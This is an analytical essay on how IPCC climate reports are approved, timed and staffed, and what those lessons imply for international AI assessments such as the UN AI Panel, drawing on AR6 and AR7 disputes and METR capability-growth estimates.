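Their method can't fully exclude a more innocent explanation. Governments consult experts at home when they prepare comments, so if British scientists wrote part of a chapter, the British government may send better comments on that chapter than on others.

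Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment in which 167 former IPCC authors judged invented government comments. Each comment was attributed to the participant's own country in half the cases and to a randomly chosen country in the other half. The participants showed no favouritism towards their own governments. This may be because they were deciding alone, without a full report to consult, but the experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. The national advantage is real, but its cause is still disputed. It mostly helps countries with many scientists, such as the United States, Britain and Germany, and it arises before the approval session begins.

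A government's request also doesn't prove that it influenced the text. Argentina asked for "plant-based diets" to be replaced with "low carbon options" in this summary, and Crippa and Bayer's data show no change in response at that stage. The same caution applies to the AR6 synthesis session of March 2023. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* covered investigations that blamed business interests for weakening the text. Testing such a claim properly would require tracing each request to the final wording and checking whether the authors had agreed to the change on scientific grounds.

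That session also ran two days over schedule, and not every country can keep up with such long meetings. Hughes found that a delegation needs at least two people to cover all-night sessions and parallel meetings. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the synthesis approvals Hughes studied, 104 typically sent only one person.

### What governments give in return

Defenders of approval argue that it makes the findings harder to disown. Field and Vicente Barros, who co-chaired the AR5 working group on impacts, wrote that approval sessions "generate broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge on climate change". In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the process "a little jewel" because it lets scientists test their explanations on the people who will use them. De Pryck, who is more critical, agrees that most government comments make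 the summary clearer and that some give theoretical statements a needed "reality check".

Approval also gives a voice to countries that supply few authors. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the recorded interventions when governments approved the three AR6 working group summaries. According to Hughes, they often spoke to support the authors or to stress the urgency of cutting emissions. Removing governments from the process would exclude these countries as well as Saudi Arabia.

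Shared ownership has limits, however. De Pryck concludes that governments can approve a finding without accepting it or acting on it. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, then had a statement added to the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

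Approval can also make an omission look like a scientific judgment. During the UN climate conference of December 2023, the United Arab Emirates, which held the presidency, claimed that there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels to limit warming to 1.5°C. A spokesperson defended the claim as quoting the science. AR6's work on cutting emissions mentions a phase-out only once, in passing, but fossil fuel producers had lobbied during approval to remove such references.

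Government approval probably makes the IPCC more influential, usually with little loss of accuracy. That loss is concentrated in the few passages most relevant to what particular countries should do. Several researchers have therefore suggested giving more prominence to the full chapters and technical summaries, which governments don't edit line by line, or moving the most political questions to a separate body.

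### Would AI assessments be freer?

Neither of the main AI assessments has an approval session. The UN AI Panel lacks one partly because richer countries resisted the link to governments that developing countries wanted.

The IPCC's record gives some support to both sides. The Caribbean states show what small countries can gain by taking part. But the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of all interventions in the AR6 working group sessions, so a similar arrangement for AI might mostly give more influence to governments that are already powerful. The disputes would probably resemble the one in Berlin. Governments might agree that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but still argue over a chart showing which countries' models had the weakest safeguards.

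Oxford's AI Governance Initiative has proposed allowing amendments by a two-thirds vote. At the IPCC, a sentence may not survive if a few governments hold out against it. If governments were the voters under the proposed rule, a sentence would stay unless two-thirds of them voted to change it, which would take 130 votes in a body with the IPCC's 195 members. One oil exporter, or one country with a large AI industry, could no longer force a deletion by holding out until everyone was tired, though the rule would not protect a finding that most governments disliked.

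Leaving governments out also has a drawback, because they can ignore a text they never agreed to. The United States commented on the 2026 International AI Safety Report but did not sign it. Still, its conduct in 2018 suggests that an approval session would not have committed it to the findings.

Independence from governments also does not limit the influence of companies. Four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members (10%) work mainly for large US technology firms. In AR6's report on cutting emissions, 6% of authors worked in the private sector, at companies including Saudi Aramco, Chevron and Toyota. The Panel's rules on shared employers and conflicts of interest limit the risk. Excluding these members would also deprive the Panel of people who know how companies build and test the most advanced systems.

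Four members can't dictate a report to the other 36. Companies have more influence over the evidence, because they control much of the safety testing. An AI company can keep an unreleased model and its test results to itself, whereas an oil company can't stop climate scientists from measuring sea temperatures. Even a panel with complete control over its wording would depend on what companies disclosed.

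If Crippa and Bayer are right about careers, companies may not need to apply pressure either. An AI researcher who hopes for a job, a grant or computing power from a company has a similar reason to favor its comments. Nobody has tested this for AI assessments. Researchers could test it if the two bodies published their drafts, every comment from a government or company, and the writers' replies, as the IPCC does for its own reviews.

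## Why does a report take six to seven years, and who would a faster one leave out?

The IPCC finished its first assessment in August 1990, 21 months after its first meeting, and each completed cycle since then has taken longer than the one before. The dates below come from a *Q&A* on the current dispute over the timetable by Carbon Brief, a British website that covers climate science and policy.

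| Cycle | Began | Last report | Length | Time taken to agree a timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Aug 1990 | 1 year 9 months | 7 months |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Dec 1995 | 3 years 10 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Third | Sep 1997 | Sep 2001 | 4 years | 1 year 1 month |
| AR4 | Apr 2002 | Nov 2007 | 5 years 7 months | 1 year 8 months |
| AR5 | Apr 2008 | Nov 2014 | 6 years 7 months | 1 year 5 months |
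| AR6 | Oct 2015 | Mar 2023 | 7 years 5 months | 1 year 11 months |
| AR7 | Jul 2023 | 2029 (planned) | about 6 years | no agreement after more than 3 years |

People who call the IPCC slow may mean that the whole cycle is long, that a new report is already some months behind the research, or that governments spend years arguing about dates. These delays have different causes, so fixing one may not shorten the others.

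### Where the years go

The IPCC spends part of each cycle rebuilding its working groups. In *Back to basics for the IPCC* (2024), Slade, Pathak and four colleagues describe the groups as franchises that last about seven years. All six worked in the offices that supported AR6's authors. When a cycle ends, each group dissolves. Governments elect new leaders, who set up a new office in the first year, usually with few of the previous staff. They then have to agree outlines and recruit authors before anyone writes a chapter.

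The workload has also grown, with far more published research to read and more review comments to answer for AR6 than for earlier reports. IPCC documents attribute the length of the AR6 cycle to the pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports.

The delay between research and publication is much shorter than the six to seven years a report takes. AR6's deadline for including papers was 31 January 2021 for the volume on physical science, 1 September 2021 for the one on impacts, and 11 October 2021 for the one on cutting emissions. Each volume came out about six months after its deadline. The synthesis report relied on all three, so much of its physical science was more than two years old when the report appeared.

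A paper that misses the deadline can wait far longer than six months, however. One accepted in February 2021 was too late for AR6's physical science volume, and the next volume will not appear before spring 2028. Unless a special report covers its subject, the paper will have waited at least seven years. The delay matters little for findings that change slowly, such as the IPCC's temperature projections from the 1990s, which still hold up, but it matters more for a subject like the ice sheets, where new studies had already made AR4 out of date when it came out.

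The need for scrutiny explains only part of the six to seven years. Defenders of the cycle usually argue that thousands of experts and nearly 200 governments can't check a long report quickly. But Sokona, an energy expert from Mali who was a vice-chair of the IPCC during AR6, estimates that one working group's report takes about four years, counting from the call for experts to plan it, and thinks authors and reviewers could save a few months of that without harming quality.

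A slow report can also leave people out, because a long cycle wears authors down. Slade and colleagues report that fewer authors took an active part as AR6 went on, and that the extra work fell harder on women, young parents, early-career researchers and authors from the Global South. AR6's co-chairs warned that a significant number of authors would not do it again.

### Attempts to speed it up

In 2017 governments discussed how to fit the IPCC's work to the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of world climate action. They considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, and a seven-year cycle with special reports written for each stocktake. The task group could not agree on a single recommendation, according to Bomzan (2026) in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, a collective of campaign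 groups that observes the talks.

Special reports get findings out sooner, but they need many of the same staff, reviewers and government delegates as the main reports. AR6's three special reports helped make it the longest cycle so far.

Since 2023, Piers Forster and colleagues have published *Indicators of Global Climate Change* outside the IPCC. It uses AR6's methods to update figures such as human-caused warming every year, and it needs no approval from governments. Yearly updates work for these figures because researchers can recalculate them, which they can't do for a judgement about, say, how well farmers are adapting to drought.

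AI could speed up the reading. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues note in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) that AI agents can produce systematic reviews in hours instead of months. Agents could screen new papers continuously, search in many languages and update draft chapters, and authors would check the results.

They object that an AI system might write a better summary while undermining the agreement between researchers and governments that gives the IPCC its political weight. Governments or campaigners could also use AI to produce rival "shadow" reports from the same papers. This is a good argument against handing the judgements to AI, but a weaker one against using it to find papers that authors would otherwise miss.

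None of these remedies deals with governments that can't agree on a date.

### Six failures to agree on AR7

In January 2024 governments agreed to publish AR7's synthesis report in 2029. They could not agree on when to publish the three working group reports, and failed again at each of the next five meetings, in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa.

The second global stocktake ends at a UN climate conference in November 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports before then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that timetable (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). They accept a physical science report in 2028 but want more time for the other two, which cover the damage from climate change and how to cut emissions.

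The Addis Ababa meeting in October 2026 was the last in-person chance to settle the matter before the end of the year. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision by then. According to Bomzan, delegates first produced seven options, on the second-to-last day, and then reduced them to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
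|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The first and third options differ by only nine or ten months. Even under the quicker options, only the physical science report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The other two reports would arrive during the political talks. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three by April 2028, but that option was dropped.

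Skea suspended the meeting in Addis Ababa without a decision. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that he called the talks a "profound disappointment". Governments also failed to agree on a budget, because some thought particular spending plans favoured one timetable over another.

They met again online at the start of December and settled only part of the 2027 budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session. They put off the timetable until the next in-person meeting. If Skea was right about the deadline, countries that wanted a later date may get one without persuading anyone. Consensus rules, which make it easier to delete a sentence than to change its meaning, also make it easier to delay a report than to speed it up.

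So far the authors have kept drafting under year-by-year plans despite the dispute. It becomes more serious in 2027, when the rival timetables set different dates for author meetings and reviews.

### Is the faster timetable unfair to poorer countries?

Countries that want more time argue that developing countries have fewer people to write and review reports. A later deadline would also give researchers there longer to publish work that AR7 could use. Patricia Nying'uro, who coordinates Kenya's work with the IPCC, has made this case.

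Supporters of the faster timetable deny that it is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that AR7 has fewer special reports than AR6. Luxembourg said the timetable was not rushed compared with AR5, which it considered a fairer comparison than AR6 because the pandemic had delayed AR6. The dates don't support this very well. AR5 took six years to reach its report on cutting emissions, the same time option 3 would allow. Option 1 would allow five years and two months, which is close to the time AR4 took, but AR4 had much less research to cover.

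Developing countries are on both sides of this debate. Sokona and 39 other IPCC authors from developing countries wrote to governments in favour of finishing the reports before the stocktake. They argued that deliberate effort does more for inclusion than extra time, and suggested networks for southern scholars, regional meetings and special issues of journals. They also warned that a stocktake without the IPCC's reports would lack an important source of southern perspectives.

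Kari De Pryck, a Geneva researcher who has studied how governments approve IPCC reports, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but that some of the comments about inclusivity were legitimate. Saudi Arabia has an obvious interest in delaying a report on cutting emissions, but Kenya has no large oil industry to protect.

### Counting authors from the Global South

When Bert Bolin became the IPCC's first chair, he argued that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists had not taken part. In 1993 the IPCC began requiring every chapter to have at least one lead author from a developing country, and its leaders now aim for about half.

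Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted more than 660 authors for AR7's three main reports. Half are citizens of Global South countries, but only 42% work at institutions there. Tandon defines the Global South as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia excluding Japan, and Oceania excluding Australia and New Zealand.

The figures differ because some scientists work outside their country of citizenship. Twenty-eight of the 59 authors at British institutions are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile, and nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India. Some scientists told Carbon Brief that it is often easier to apply through an institution in the north. A few people move the other way, and only five of the 13 authors at Saudi institutions are Saudi citizens. The 42% is a record, but the 50% can't be checked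 against every earlier report because the IPCC did not publish citizenship for all of them.

Neither figure shows the large differences within the Global South. All of Africa has around 70 authors, not many more than Britain, and ten of them work at the University of Cape Town.

A seat on the author team does not guarantee influence either. Authors assess published research, and researchers in poorer countries find it harder to publish. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read a paper in English and 51% more to write one. Slade and colleagues describe authors who had to work at awkward hours or could not open shared documents because their countries lacked access to Google Docs. In practice, the richer of the two co-chairs' countries hosts and pays for each working group's main office.

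Emissions scenarios present a similar problem. Relatively few research teams, many of them in richer countries, can run the large computer models that produce these scenarios. Authors from elsewhere can criticise the assumptions, but they can only assess scenarios that a team has already produced.

Meetings exclude people as well. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* describes how the Hangzhou talks overran by more than 30 hours, and how many delegations from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave before the final decisions. Meeting online saves time and travel, but more than 30 African countries warned the IPCC about unreliable electricity and internet connections before the online session of December 2026. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

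### How quickly would an AI report go out of date?

A delay of several years would be far worse for a report on AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. In July, the UN AI Panel had put the doubling time at four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The Panel's range may draw on METR's data, so the two estimates don't necessarily confirm each other.

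The growth factor over a period is 2 raised to the power of the period's length divided by the doubling time. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the growth factor over six months is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times | over 10 million times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | about 2 million times |
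| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | about 4,100 times |

The length of tasks AI can handle would therefore roughly triple in the six months between AR6's deadlines and its publication. The Panel's range implies that it would double 12 to 21 times over a seven-year cycle.

The last column is not a forecast. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, and 12 doublings would turn that into more than 50 years of full-time work. Shortages of energy or data could slow the trend long before then. The figures also measure only capability, while risk depends as well on a model's safeguards and on who can use it. Still, even at the slowest of these rates, a description of what AI can do would be badly out of date after a year.

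### What the AI bodies give up for speed

International reports on AI have been published much faster than any IPCC assessment. The UN AI Panel first met in March 2026, published its preliminary report about four months later, and published its first thematic brief less than three months after that. The International AI Safety Report published Key Updates in October and November 2025, between its first and second full editions.

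A faster report leaves less time for checking. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 safety report, according to Bengio and colleagues, while AR6 had thousands of reviewers. Thematic briefs receive less review than the Panel's annual reports. The research being assessed has often had less checking too, because AI researchers publish much of their important work without waiting for peer review. A fast assessment is more likely to repeat a mistake, though its authors can correct it within months.

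Short deadlines also favour people who read English easily, have staff to help them and already know the researchers at AI companies. The Panel's membership partly offsets this. Its 40 members come from all five UN regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). No more than two members may share a nationality, so no country can hold more than 5% of the seats. By comparison, British institutions supply about 9% of AR7's authors.

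But the evidence comes from far fewer countries than the panel's members do. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. A few companies in those countries know most about the newest models. Researchers elsewhere can study how well a chatbot works in Swahili, or how AI affects call-centre jobs in Manila, but such studies take time and money. A panel that reports every year may therefore have plenty of test results from California but little evidence about how people use the products elsewhere.

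### Two reports instead of one

In August 2024, before the UN had agreed to create its panel, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed dividing the work. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and inclusive while also winning governments' support.

They wanted the UN to produce a broad report every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI. An organization outside the UN, perhaps the OECD or the International Science Council, would permanently host this second report. The two teams could share advisers and hold joint events, but the scientists would publish without waiting for the UN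 report.

The UN instead chose an independent Panel that reports annually, so there are now two fast assessments and no slow one that governments help to write. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might water down the discussion of risk and still fail to win political support. The Panel's stark report in July suggests that the fear of dilution was misplaced. The concern about political support is better supported, since the United States objected to the Panel, though it might well have rejected an intergovernmental body too.

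Governments can't agree on a publication date for AR7, which is a reason for caution about adding a slower report on AI. They might do no better with AI, where commercial and military rivalry is stronger. A deadlock would do less damage under the Carnegie plan than at the IPCC, because the yearly report would continue. The slower report would have to leave current capabilities to the yearly one and cover questions that will still matter in several years, such as how to measure AI's effects on jobs or which countries lack the means to test the systems they use. Researchers in poorer countries would then have time to contribute their own evidence.
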